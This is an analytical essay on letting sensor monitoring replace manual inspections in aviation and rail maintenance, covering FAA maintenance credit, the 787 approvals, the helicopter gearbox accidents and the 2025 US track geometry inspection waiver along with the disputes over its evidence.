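Maintenance credit is a regulator's permission to let monitoring replace or change a required maintenance task. Rajamani gives the example of bearings in a jet engine. A damaged bearing sheds metal into the oil, where small magnetic plugs called chip detectors collect it, and a mechanic might inspect the plugs every 100 flight hours. Suppose the manufacturer adds a sensor that continuously estimates the amount of debris in the oil and raises an alert when there is too much. If the mechanic now needs to inspect the plugs only every 500 hours, the airline avoids four of every five inspections.

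Without credit, the sensor's readings are only advisory and the 100-hour inspections continue. If the sensor misses a damaged bearing, a mechanic may still find the metal within 100 hours. With credit, the bearing could stay in use for up to 500 hours before the next inspection.

Suppose a damaged bearing sheds metal for 300 hours before it fails, and each inspection has a 70% chance of finding the damage. Inspections every 100 hours give the mechanic three chances, so about 2.7% of failing bearings are missed, if the chances are independent. With inspections every 500 hours, only 60% of failing bearings get even one inspection, and 58% go undetected. To keep the engine as safe as before, the sensor must therefore catch at least 95% of failing bearings, and more if it tends to miss the same ones as the mechanic.

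To show with 95% confidence that the sensor detects at least 95% of failing engine bearings, the manufacturer would need about 60 failing bearings, which few manufacturers would want to wait for, and the sensor would have to detect all of them.

### The FAA's conditions

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airline can use monitoring for credit. Its guidance, Advisory Circular 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), treats the sensors, data link and ground computers as one system.

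The monitoring system needs design approval. Normally, the aircraft's manufacturer, or another company that modifies the aircraft, must satisfy the FAA that the system suits its purpose. The airline then needs its own authorisation, known as D302. It must give at least 90 days' notice, identify the aircraft involved and say which part of its organisation is responsible. It can pay another company to run the monitoring but remains responsible for the result.

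The first step is to rate how serious a failure of the monitored part would be. This rating, called the part's criticality, affects how often the sensors must take readings, how the data must be sent and what standard the analysis must meet. If the monitoring fulfils an existing safety requirement, such as an airworthiness directive (a legal order to correct an unsafe condition), the FAA treats the part as critical by default.

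An airline may use monitoring data as its only evidence that a system is safe, for example by checking a function remotely instead of opening the component to test it. Whoever takes responsibility for that decision must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Staff who only adjust inspection intervals may not need one, but they need training. An analyst without a certificate can therefore recommend declaring an aircraft fit to fly but can't make the decision.

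The airline also has to plan for missing data. The aircraft can sometimes store readings and send them later, but otherwise a mechanic may have to do the original manual task, so the airline still needs people who can do it. The FAA expects training to cover what to do when data are missing, but the circular doesn't ask airlines to test how well mechanics still carry out inspections they now rarely perform.

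Monitoring may never replace the inspection of Required Inspection Items. These are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, so a second qualified person has to inspect the work. A sensor can show that a control surface moves correctly after a repair without showing that the mechanic fitted the locking pin.

#### Reporting the system's mistakes

Many airlines must run a continuing analysis and surveillance system, a programme that checks whether their maintenance works, and the FAA wants them to include the monitoring in it. Operators that don't need such a programme should instead report two kinds of monitoring mistake to the FAA and the manufacturer. One is missing a fault that the monitoring was certified to find and that maintenance later confirmed. The other is reporting a fault that a workshop test did not confirm.

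These reports cover both missed faults and false alarms, which is more than most of the military programmes described earlier could measure. But operators can report a missed fault only if somebody finds it, and mechanics have fewer chances to find one when monitoring replaces an inspection. The number of reported misses could therefore fall even if the monitoring gets worse. The circular doesn't ask operators to inspect a random sample of parts that the system has passed.

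Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, find a more basic gap, which is that the FAA doesn't specify what evidence would show that the monitoring is effective. The FAA lists the subjects that a manufacturer must cover, such as data transmission and ground equipment, but leaves the details to the manufacturer.

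#### Guidance, and the 2025 update

The circular is guidance and has no legal force of its own. An airline may comply with the regulations in another way, but it still needs the FAA's authorisation to use monitoring for credit.

The FAA updated the text in December 2025 and labelled the changes editorial. The original version stated that monitoring needs both design approval and operational authorisation when it is the only source of information for these decisions. The new version instead states that using monitoring does not relieve an operator of any existing requirement for either. The update kept the ban on replacing Required Inspection Items, the rules on certified staff and the two kinds of report, so it probably makes little practical difference.

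### How MSG-3 changed

Before an airline can get credit for dropping a task, the manufacturer, airlines and regulators must decide which tasks the aircraft needs. For airliners, they use a method called MSG-3. Its predecessors date from the 1960s, when the industry was trying to avoid unnecessary work. Rajamani reports that a major structural inspection took 4 million hours of labour on the Douglas DC-8 but only 66,000 on the much larger Boeing 747, and attributes much of the difference to the new approach.

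MSG-3 originally had two levels of analysis. At Level 1, analysts consider how serious each failure would be. At Level 2, they look at its causes and choose a task, such as lubricating a part, inspecting it or replacing it after a set time. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, they recommend redesigning the system.

Aviation authorities vote on changes to the method through the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB). The board has approved a third level, first proposed in a 2018 paper, at which analysts decide whether monitoring can do the job of a task chosen at Level 2. Monitoring that replaces the whole task is called an alternative, and monitoring combined with an inspection is called a hybrid. In the engine example, the oil sensor with a 500-hour inspection is a hybrid, while the sensor alone would be an alternative.

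Meissner and colleagues criticise the board's papers from 2018 and 2021 for requiring monitoring to be effective without explaining how to measure that. The board has since approved changes from a 2023 paper on that subject.

MSG-3 always begins with a conventional task, so analysts can compare the monitoring with it and the airline can fall back on it. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, wants its members to keep the option of conventional maintenance. However, ARP7122, a May 2025 document from SAE International, sets out how to design monitoring into an aircraft without a conventional backup. Its checklist of nine questions covers the reasons for using monitoring, the protection against its failures and the need to keep validating it.

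Rajamani uses the term "airworthiness credit" for such cases, because there is no earlier inspection from which to calculate a saving. There is also no record of how many faults mechanics used to find, so it would be harder to tell whether the monitoring is as good as a manual inspection.

### The Boeing 787

The 787 was one of the first airliners to benefit. According to Boeing, an August 2023 revision of the aircraft's maintenance review board report, which sets out its minimum scheduled maintenance, allowed much wider use of monitoring. Boeing lists three initial tasks for which airlines can now use sensor data:

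| Task | Conventional method | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Brake wear | Manual check every 100 flights | Assessment every flight |
| Tyre pressure | Manual check | Daily check, using data from engine start |
| Fuel filter | Inspection | Alert that the filter is close to bypass, using data from take-off |

A fuel filter goes into bypass when it is so clogged that fuel flows round it instead of through it.

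Brake wear and tyre pressure are fairly easy cases because sensors can measure them directly and the readings are easy to verify with a gauge. Monitoring them doesn't require predicting a failure, as it would for a bearing. The sensors also take readings more often than mechanics did, so they should detect unusually fast brake wear sooner.

When monitoring replaces an inspection, the main loss is the chance to notice other faults. A mechanic checking a brake might also see a cut in the tyre or a leaking hydraulic line. The loss may be small, because pilots and mechanics still look over the aircraft at other times. Boeing's articles promote the product and give no figures for worn brakes or soft tyres that the system missed.

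Before these approvals, Boeing used monitoring mostly to advise airlines. In its *Predictive Maintenance Newsletter*, Boeing presents the move into scheduled maintenance as a separate product. Its engineers are also working on ways to measure whether alerts remain effective, using the alert life cycle described earlier. The company plans to extend the approach to its other wide-body aircraft and eventually to its whole range. One Boeing engineer expects bigger benefits from the next generation of aircraft, and the company suggests that a future MSG-4 could let airlines remove healthy-looking parts when software predicts they will fail. That would be much harder to validate, since examining a removed part can't show when it would have failed.

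### Monitoring helicopter gearboxes

Helicopters have used this kind of monitoring for longer. A helicopter's main rotor depends on a single gearbox, with no backup if it breaks up. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) measures vibration in the gearbox, shafts and rotors, and records how hard the crew has used the helicopter. Software on the ground then checks the data for signs of damage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the vibration part "vibration health monitoring".

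The FAA's helicopter guidance is more specific than its circular for airlines. According to Meissner and colleagues, anyone seeking credit under the helicopter guidance must describe exactly what the monitoring will do, understand the physics of the fault, choose a suitable way to validate the method and plan a controlled introduction to service.

Direct evidence comes from the helicopter itself, such as a fault that developed while the system was recording or a test in which engineers deliberately unbalanced a rotor. Indirect evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a test rig with a damaged gearbox or a similar type of helicopter. Indirect evidence is easier to collect but less convincing, for the same reason that laboratory results for bearings often don't apply to new machines.

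Direct evidence is hard to get for the most dangerous faults, because nobody would fly with a cracked gear to test whether the sensors detect it. It is also hard to show that a 500-hour inspection interval is safe without running some gearboxes for 500 hours. Meissner and colleagues note that developers often rely on simulations and assume that a model that works on the available test data will also work beyond that data.

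A controlled introduction deals with part of the problem. At first the operator keeps the old inspections and compares their findings with the monitoring results, much as in shadow running. If the two agree, the operator can lengthen the interval in steps, perhaps from 100 hours to 150 and then 200. A missed fault at any step should do less harm than it would after a sudden change to 500 hours. But if the fault is rare, the two may agree for years only because no helicopter had it.

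#### An early trial of machine learning

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has studied machine learning for these systems. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), a CAA paper based on a report by GE Aviation, describes how a method called advanced anomaly detection was developed and evaluated in service. An ordinary system compares each vibration measure with its own threshold. The new method learned which combinations of readings were normal, so it could flag an unusual combination even when no single reading was extreme.

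According to the CAA's summary, the aim was to improve the analysis of data that helicopters were already collecting. The method therefore needed no new sensors, but it could not detect a fault that did not affect that data.

The CAA regarded the work on gearboxes and shafts as a success and commissioned a second study, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*. It used data from three tail rotor failures and a database of past readings from Super Puma helicopters operated by Bristow. Three failures are useful for developing a method but too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 29% even if the method detected all three.

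### Two gearbox failures

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, was flying workers from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main rotor gearbox failed and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2011 that one of the gearbox's planet gears, the small gears that travel around a central gear, had broken from fatigue.

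The only warning came on 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, when maintenance staff found a metal particle on a chip detector in the gearbox. They discussed it with the manufacturer by telephone and email, but the two sides misunderstood each other. Nobody opened that part of the gearbox to look for more particles, and the staff did not recognise the first one as a sign that the planet gear was failing.

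The existing detection methods gave no further warning. Vibration monitoring was poor at finding damage in planet gears, which move around inside the gearbox while the sensors are fixed to the outside. The gearbox also contained a ring of magnets that trapped debris, and the investigators found that this made particles from the planet gears less likely to reach a detector.

Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, a newer model from the same family crashed near Turøy in Norway. The helicopter, LN-OJF, also lost its main rotor, and all 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway reported in 2018 that the same type of part, a planet gear in the second stage of the gearbox, had failed. This time neither the chip detectors nor the vibration monitoring had given a warning, and the investigators found no sign that the operator's maintenance had contributed.

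The crack had started at a tiny pit in the gear's surface and grown beneath the surface. Engineers had expected a damaged gear to shed metal for some time before it broke, but this one shed too little to give a warning. The people who designed and certified the gearbox had not foreseen that kind of failure.

| | G-REDL, 2009 | LN-OJF, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip detectors | Collected one particle | Gave no warning |
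| Vibration monitoring | Gave no warning | Gave no warning |
| People | Misread the particle | Had no sign to act on |

For G-REDL, a better response to the particle might have prevented the accident. A rule that staff must open the gearbox unless they can prove a particle is harmless would have made the decision depend less on a telephone conversation. For LN-OJF, more frequent checks of the chip detectors would probably not have helped much, because a mechanic who inspects a plug by hand relies on the same debris as an electronic detector.

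Workshop examinations might have revealed the weakness earlier. The Norwegian investigators found that few of these planet gears had reached their intended service life before being rejected, and that the manufacturer had not systematically examined the rejected gears to understand the damage. This reference check was available because the gears were already out of the gearbox.

EASA grounded the helicopters in June 2016 and let them fly again that October, on conditions that included replacing one design of planet gear, shortening the gears' service life and checking more often for particles. The first two measures didn't depend on detecting a crack. They follow the same logic as MSG-3, which calls for a redesign when no maintenance task can keep a system safe.

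The accidents don't show that helicopter monitoring is useless, because investigators study the faults that monitoring missed, and removing a gearbox in time rarely leads to a public report.

### Does certification delay useful tools?

Maintenance accounts for up to 20% of an airline's direct operating costs, and most scheduled inspections find nothing to repair. Meissner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines argue that unclear rules have slowed the use of monitoring. Companies tend to use it on less critical systems, or add it to existing inspections, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles there.

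As with the unflagged pumps, though, an inspection that usually finds nothing may still be worth doing if a missed fault would cost enough.

Helicopter companies made a stronger complaint when EASA proposed new guidance on vibration monitoring in 2022. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), GPMS International, which makes monitoring systems, argues that stricter demands will raise prices and lead some operators to fly without any monitoring. It claims that modern systems can give more than 50 hours' warning of a mechanical problem. It also says that past efforts to win credit, notably at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, cost millions and only slightly lengthened the intervals between overhauls.

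GPMS has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its argument is plausible for systems that only give advice. If the required inspections continue, an imperfect monitor can still find faults they miss. The main danger is that mechanics will become less careful because they trust the monitor.

EASA rejected the comment. It replied that it had changed only its guidance on how to comply, not the requirements, and that an operator can still install a system on a "no safety/no hazard" basis without following that guidance. This largely answers the complaint for operators who choose to fit monitoring and don't want credit, but less so for those whose operating rules require monitoring, because the guidance also applies to them.

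Airbus Helicopters objected to the safety targets in the draft. In one case, as Airbus read it, a mechanical failure and a failure of the monitoring could each occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The chance of both together would be one in 100 trillion per flight hour, which is 100,000 times stricter than the usual limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Airbus warned that manufacturers might need two or three copies of a monitoring system to meet such targets, and would leave the system out because of the cost and weight.

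The arithmetic is right if the two failures are independent and the estimate for the mechanical part is sound. LN-OJF shows that both assumptions can be wrong. The gear failed in an unforeseen way, and the crack produced almost no signs that the monitoring could detect. Two or three copies of the same system would have missed it too. That is a reason for caution about credit, but it also suggests that duplicating equipment is a poor use of money if the weakness is an undetectable fault.

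Regulators have more reason to be cautious when monitoring replaces an inspection than when it only adds to one. Airlines can already get credit for monitoring brakes and tyres, where a mechanic with a gauge can quickly check whether the sensor is right. For a cracked gear inside a gearbox, there may be too few failures to prove that monitoring works, however much a manufacturer spends on certification. Clearer standards for sensitivity and false alarms would help with the cases in between, such as the oil sensor, because manufacturers would know in advance how much evidence to collect.

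## Railways: automated track measurement with fewer visual inspections

On 5 December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) gave US railroads a five-year waiver from part of its track inspection rules. A railroad that measures its track by machine every month can now halve the number of visual inspections on many of its lines.

The track geometry measurement system uses lasers and cameras on a locomotive or rail car to measure the position of the rails, including the gauge (the distance between them) and the difference in their heights. Like the hot-box detectors at East Palestine, it compares each reading with a fixed limit. It doesn't predict faults and doesn't have to use machine learning. The waiver is still a useful example because FRA had to decide which human checks to keep and how to find out whether those were enough.

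Some railroads also use machine learning. Jefferies (2026), the head of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), told the US Senate that BNSF Railway has one system that measures track geometry and another that uses AI to find broken rails and similar faults in photographs. The waiver depends only on geometry measurement.

### From test programmes to a national waiver

On most busy lines, an inspector must visually check the track twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Railroads may measure track geometry as often as they like without a waiver, but they need one to do fewer visual inspections. The relevant comparison is therefore between automated measurement with the usual visual inspections and automated measurement with fewer of them.

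The Long Island Rail Road has worked under such a waiver since the 1970s, with one visual inspection a week and a geometry run every quarter. The change began for the big freight railroads in 2018, when FRA approved test programmes. BNSF's programme covered 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. According to *Trains* magazine's *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, inspectors there visited twice a month, once a week or three times a week, depending on location and track class.

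The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, sued to stop the BNSF test. FRA replied that it could not test a new mix of inspections while the old ones continued. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019).

To learn which faults automated measurement misses, it is better to run both checks for a while without reducing either, and compare what they find on the same track. FRA was right, though, that nobody can observe the effect of fewer visual inspections without reducing them.

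In January 2021, FRA let BNSF continue and add its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. In 2022 it refused to let BNSF add the line to Seattle and refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern. The agency wanted to wait for an advisory committee to agree on a national approach. The committee's working group met 11 times, and the task closed in March 2024 without agreement.

By then BNSF had gone to court. In the first ruling, *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Smith (2023) wrote that FRA had barely given a reason for its refusal. FRA refused again, with a longer explanation. It said that automated inspections cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, ties (the beams under the rails), joint bars, switches or crossings. In June 2024, in a second ruling of the same name, Smith (2024) ordered FRA to expand the waiver. A third judge agreed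 that the refusal was flawed but thought the court should not dictate the outcome to a safety agency.

The court found that FRA had known of these limits in 2021, had granted the waiver anyway, and had not explained why it changed its mind. It did not find that FRA's list was wrong, so the rulings are weak evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

The test programmes did not settle the question either. In its letter granting the 2025 waiver, FRA (2025) reports that several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests. FRA concluded only that the tests had shown "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement.

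In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule that would have required track geometry runs without reducing visual inspections. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) opposed it and applied for a waiver in April 2025.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

Each class of track has a maximum speed and its own geometry limits. Under the waiver, a defect is a measurement bad enough to put the track in a lower class, so trains must slow down. A serious defect, which FRA calls a "multiclass drop", lowers the track by two or more classes. The table compares the ordinary rule, the AAR's request in Gordon's *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025), and the waiver.

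| | Ordinary rule | Request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels along each track itself | Every two weeks | Every month | Every two weeks |
| Geometry run | Not required at ordinary speeds | Monthly | Monthly |
| Limit on defects per 100 miles tested | None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on serious defects per 100 miles tested | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
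| Deadline for a machine-found defect | None specific to the machine | 72 hours after the run, or 48 if serious | 24 hours after review, or at once if serious |
| Full visual inspections return | Not applicable | After two months over a limit | The week after a limit is exceeded |

FRA chose weekly inspections because that was the most common frequency in the test programmes. It planned to consider further cuts after the first year.

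After each run, a trained and qualified person reviews the data. Every reading beyond a limit counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it an error. One such error is a jump in the gauge reading at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross. Somebody must then measure every remaining defect on site, and the railroad must protect the track, usually by repairing it or slowing the trains.

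#### When the clock starts

The deadlines in FRA's waiver look much stricter than the ones the railroads proposed, but they start later, when the reviewer validates the data rather than at the time of the run.

If the machine records an ordinary defect at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer validates it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the railroad has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to protect the track, 87 hours after the run. The railroad's own proposal would have required it to check the defect on site or act on it by 6 p.m. on Monday.

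FRA requires the review "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but sets no fixed time limit. Its list of items for the monthly reports includes the date of each run but not the time of the review, although railroads must also report whatever is needed to show compliance. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce.

An inspector who finds the same defect on foot must act immediately. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators objected to this difference when the railroads first proposed their deadlines. FRA answers that it has seen no problems with the 24-hour deadline, which BNSF followed under an earlier waiver.

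#### What a week between inspections means

Either automated measurement or a visual inspection can trigger the repair of a geometry defect, so adding automated measurement should raise the chance of finding one. But visual inspection is often the only check for a rotten tie or a missing bolt, and the waiver halves how often it is required.

In the highway bridge trials described earlier, inspectors reported loose bolts 24% of the time. Suppose track inspectors have the same 24% chance of noticing a loose fastener on every visit, regardless of whether they missed it before. The fastener would go unnoticed for an average of 13 days with two visits a week, 26 days with one, and 56 days with two a month. With a 70% chance, the averages would be about 3, 7 and 14 days. The real delays could be longer, since an inspector who overlooks a fault once may well overlook it again.

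Whether an extra two weeks matters depends on how fast the fault grows. Gordon argues that faults the machine can't detect tend to grow slowly. That is plausible for rotting ties but not for a washout, where water carries away the ground under the track. The waiver leaves other required inspections in place, including special ones after severe weather.

### What the waiver data can show

#### Defect rates

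The two limits are the waiver's main safety test, but they apply only to the defects the equipment reports. If a route had three defects per 100 miles and a badly adjusted laser missed half of them, the reported rate would be 1.5, and the railroad would meet the limit because its equipment was faulty. FRA requires a record that the system was working properly during each run, which should reveal a dead sensor but may not reveal one whose readings are slightly wrong.

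The result also depends on how the railroad groups its routes. Each railroad proposes its own groups, and FRA applies the limits to the average for each group. In a group of 10,000 miles, one 100-mile route could have 30 defects while the rest averaged 1.5 per 100 miles. The group's average would be 1.8, so visual inspections could stay at once a week even on the route with 30 defects.

Small groups have the opposite problem, because a single serious defect exceeds the 0.1 limit unless the railroad has tested at least 1,000 miles. Union Pacific has divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, so one serious defect in a monthly run would return a typical group to full inspections. BNSF has put nearly 24,000 miles into two groups. If these are about equal in size, each can have about 12 serious defects per run without exceeding the limit. The rule gives railroads a reason to form large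 groups, though FRA tells them to consider how similar the routes and traffic are.

#### False alarms and missed defects

The site visits measure precision, but nobody has to visit the readings that the reviewer dismissed as errors. A reviewer who dismisses a real defect leaves it in the track and lowers the railroad's defect rate. FRA can ask for the underlying data, so it could have a second person review a random sample of dismissals without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

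FRA has its own measurement cars, which can find defects that a railroad's system missed. Suppose one covers a route the day after the railroad's run and finds 40 defects, 36 of which the railroad's system had also recorded. The railroad system's estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a likely range of about 76% to 97%. At two defects per 100 miles, the FRA car would need to cover 2,000 miles to find 40 defects. If it ran three weeks later, defects that formed after the railroad's run could be mistaken for ones its system missed.

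The waiver states that FRA "may" make this comparison but doesn't specify how often. An overview of the agency's engineering work (FRA, 2025) lists support for the waivers among the programme's tasks. The comparison would still cover only track geometry, since the agency's cars would fail to detect a rotten tie for the same reason as the railroad's.

Finding other missed faults requires inspecting the track again. FRA can pause the waiver if its own inspectors' reports differ greatly from the railroad's. None of the waiver's conditions requires a second inspection of a random sample of track, which would show how many faults now go unnoticed between weekly visits.

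#### Slow orders

A slow order requires trains to reduce speed on a stretch of track. It also changes what counts as a defect, because the limits are looser at lower speeds. Track that is too uneven for trains at 60 miles an hour may be acceptable at 40.

A railroad could put a blanket slow order on a bad route just before the geometry run, record few defects, and then restore the old speed without repairing anything. FRA calls this data manipulation and warns railroads against it. FRA encourages railroads to slow trains as a precaution, but the slow order must stay in place until they have repaired the track.

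Railroads must keep records of the repair work but have to show them only if FRA asks. The monthly reports give the track's normal class and any earlier slow order for each defect. They don't have to list slow orders on stretches where the machine found no defects, which is where evidence of this trick would appear. FRA could check for it by comparing train speeds in the weeks before and after each run.

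#### Railroads that never cut inspections

A railroad can join the waiver and still inspect its track twice a week. FRA says that data from such a railroad can't show that fewer inspections are safe. Each railroad must therefore report how much it has actually reduced inspections, for example from 2 a week to 1.2. It should also record why each inspection was made, so that extra visits in hot weather don't hide a cut in the routine ones.

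Derailments are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to show a small change in risk. If track faults normally caused 50 derailments a year on the waiver routes, chance alone could put the number between about 36 and 64, so a 20% rise could easily go unnoticed. The railroads also chose which routes to include and when to start, so a comparison with other routes would partly reflect those choices.

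### "200 times more defects"

*Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), an AAR fact sheet, says that in one test, automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. Gordon's petition takes the figure from the 2023 court ruling, which attributes it to FRA's findings on BNSF's first test route. The ruling also gives BNSF's own figures of 4.54 defects per 100 miles for automated inspection and 0.01 for visual inspection, a ratio of 454 to 1. It doesn't explain how the defects were counted in either case.

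Recent counts of geometry defects give much smaller ratios. BMWED summarised the data that railroads filed for the month before they joined the waiver. At BNSF, machines found 719 defects and inspectors found 156 geometry defects, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. At Union Pacific, the figures were 35 and 16. The machines detected some defects more than once, so the true ratios may be lower.

Part of the gap may come from measuring defects per mile. An inspector who visits twice a week covers the same track almost nine times a month. If BNSF counted all of those miles, the defects an inspector found would be divided by almost nine times the distance of a monthly machine run. A ratio of 5 to 1 in defects would then become more than 40 to 1 in defects per mile. This would not explain all of the difference, and the test route may have been unusual.

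The machine measures geometry better than inspectors do, and the union agrees. But BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects that month, while its machines found 10. The inspectors may have found more because they visited more often and reached fast-growing defects first. If so, fewer visits would leave some of the worst geometry defects in the track for longer.

The railroads' other main evidence is a 92% fall in defect rates on the routes in the test programmes and waivers, from 3.08 per 100 miles beforehand to 0.24 over the life of the programmes. This is good evidence that frequent measurement, followed by repairs, improves track geometry. It provides little evidence about the effect of cutting visual inspections, because some of the railroads hadn't cut them and the rate doesn't include the faults that only inspectors look for.

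Railroads also expect fewer injuries if inspectors spend less time on the track. The Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* cites an analysis by MxV Rail, the AAR's research company, in which inspectors' time on the track fell by about a quarter after inspections dropped to once a week. This figure measures exposure rather than injuries. FRA will accept a claim of fewer injuries only if a railroad can link the decrease to the inspections, so a fall in injuries among train crews would not count.

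### "Only 26% of defects"

The best-known figure from the union BMWED is that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. Cardwell (2025), the union's president, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell* that the figure is based on the 23 kinds of defect that federal rules require inspectors to look for. Six of them, or 26%, concern geometry.

The figure is therefore a share of the defect types on a list, and would be the same whether geometry defects made up 1% or 90% of the defects in the track. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement by the transport union federation TTD, correctly refers to "types of defects", but BMWED's own website describes the figure as 26% of "all track related defects". Another union, SMART-TD (2025), quotes Cardwell as saying that there are 27 types and machines can detect 27%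 of them.

In the filings that BMWED summarised, geometry defects made up less than 26% of recorded defects. They were about 11% of all the defects that inspectors and machines found at BNSF, and 8% at Union Pacific. The share of derailments that each kind of defect causes would be more useful, because a simple count gives a minor fault the same weight as a broken rail. Cardwell told Congress that the machines don't check for the defects behind most track-caused derailments, but gave no figure.

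The AAR replies that faults in ties, spikes and ballast (the stones under the track) usually show up in the geometry as well. FRA made a similar argument in the 2019 court case. This is true of many faults once they are bad enough for the rails to move. Before then, an inspector may notice a split tie that a machine measuring only the rails can't detect.

Automated systems can also detect some of the other 17 kinds of defect. In 2025, BNSF's photographic system found 1,900 defects, including broken rails, over at least 160,000 miles. Jefferies testified that it found most of them long before an inspector would have.

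#### Defects that nobody wants to find

The defects a system detects also depend on which ones its owner chooses to look for. Murphy (2026), of the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reported a talk by Matthew Keller, a BNSF manager, about load-bearing defects. These occur when a piece of metal gets stuck between the rail and the plate that supports it, and the rail can break. Keller said BNSF could "very easily" train its photographic system to find them but had chosen not to, because there were thousands and each would require trains to slow to 25 miles an hour.

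BNSF said that these were Keller's personal views, that the system would need much more development to find such defects reliably, and that the company was concentrating on defects it considered riskier. Keller also said BNSF had no data linking load-bearing defects to derailments. FRA's defect manual warns that load-bearing defects can make a rail fail suddenly.

Inspectors had the same incentive. In a 2024 investigation at BNSF, FRA found that they seemed reluctant to report defects that required a speed restriction and often left load-bearing defects out of their reports. BNSF says it has since changed how it evaluates inspectors.

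Two very different checks at the same company can therefore miss the same fault because reporting it would be expensive. An outside inspector whose employer doesn't pay for the delays might solve this problem, but better sensors would not.

### The first months of the waiver

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF started on its southern routes a week later. The union BMWED says it has confirmed that both cut visual inspections to once a week. CSX told FRA that it would start on 1 July, and BNSF's northern routes were due to follow on 5 July. The union estimates that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track of the largest US freight railroads.

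In its analysis of the first monthly reports, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the union BMWED counted about 3,573 defects found by inspectors and 454 found by machines. The figures on its website for the same month add up to about 3,170 and 247, and the union doesn't explain the difference. Both sets of figures compare all kinds of visual defect with geometry defects, so they show that inspectors still find many defects but not how well the machines work.

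Both railroads reported defects that inspectors found after the machine had passed. The union takes this as evidence against the claim that machines find defects earlier. Some of these defects were probably kinds the machine doesn't measure, and others may have developed after the run. For the geometry defects, FRA could check the stored readings for the same spot. If the reading was already over the limit, the software or the reviewer missed the defect. If the reading was normal, either the defect is new or the machine measured the track inaccurately.

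BMWED complains that neither railroad supplied the full geometry readings with its application, only summaries and lists of exceptions. Without the readings, outsiders can't make this check.

BNSF also reported more than 1,000 miles of track that the machines had not tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. On three Union Pacific routes, the rate of serious defects was above the limit, so the waiver requires a return to two visual inspections a week. Three derailments occurred on Union Pacific's waiver routes in just over a month, but the union doesn't give their causes or say how many would be normal there. BNSF's first report contained no derailment data.

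The union wants Congress to pass the Secure Tracks Act, which would write the twice-weekly visual inspections into law and allow automated measurement only as an addition. That would protect the visual inspections, but it would also prevent anyone from learning whether one a week is enough.

#### Altoona

Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, on a Norfolk Southern line that came under the waiver on 2 August. Two of the derailments happened after that date, on 11 August and 23 October.

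Norfolk Southern said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If that is right, the two derailments are not evidence about the effect of fewer inspections under the waiver. A year without derailments on the same line would not be evidence that fewer inspections are safe, either. FRA requires the railroad to report the actual number of inspections, so the inspection records should show whether its account is correct.

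### Toronto: too much reliance on looking

A derailment in Toronto shows the weakness of the opposite arrangement, with frequent visual inspections and few measurements. On 2 February 2026, a GO Transit commuter train came off the track just outside Union Station. Nobody was hurt, but the accident disrupted services for days.

Metrolinx, the agency that runs GO Transit, published its investigation in September. The Canadian Press' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reports that the screws holding the rail were loose, missing or degraded across nine ties in a row, and that the rail had shifted by about 3.5 centimetres. Each plate had two screws, although a standard introduced the year before required four.

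The investigators found that an inspector can't reliably judge by eye how firmly a screw still holds. Metrolinx measured the track's geometry only once a year, and the derailment happened before the next measurement was due. More thorough tests of the fastenings were optional.

Monthly geometry runs, as in the US waiver, would have been more likely to catch the problem. A heavy measurement car pushes the rails apart where the screws are weak, which an inspector on foot can't do. But the runs would have helped only if the rail had begun to move at least a few weeks before the accident, and the published findings don't show when it did.

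Some of the evidence was also visible. An inspector can see that there are two screws where there should be four, and that one is missing. The investigators mention "limited inspection prompts" as one of the causes, so the inspectors may not have had clear instructions to check the screws. *New details about GO train derailment near Union Station* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the investigation called for better implementation of track standards as well as stronger inspection. Adding a count of the screws on each plate to an inspection checklist would have taken very little effort.
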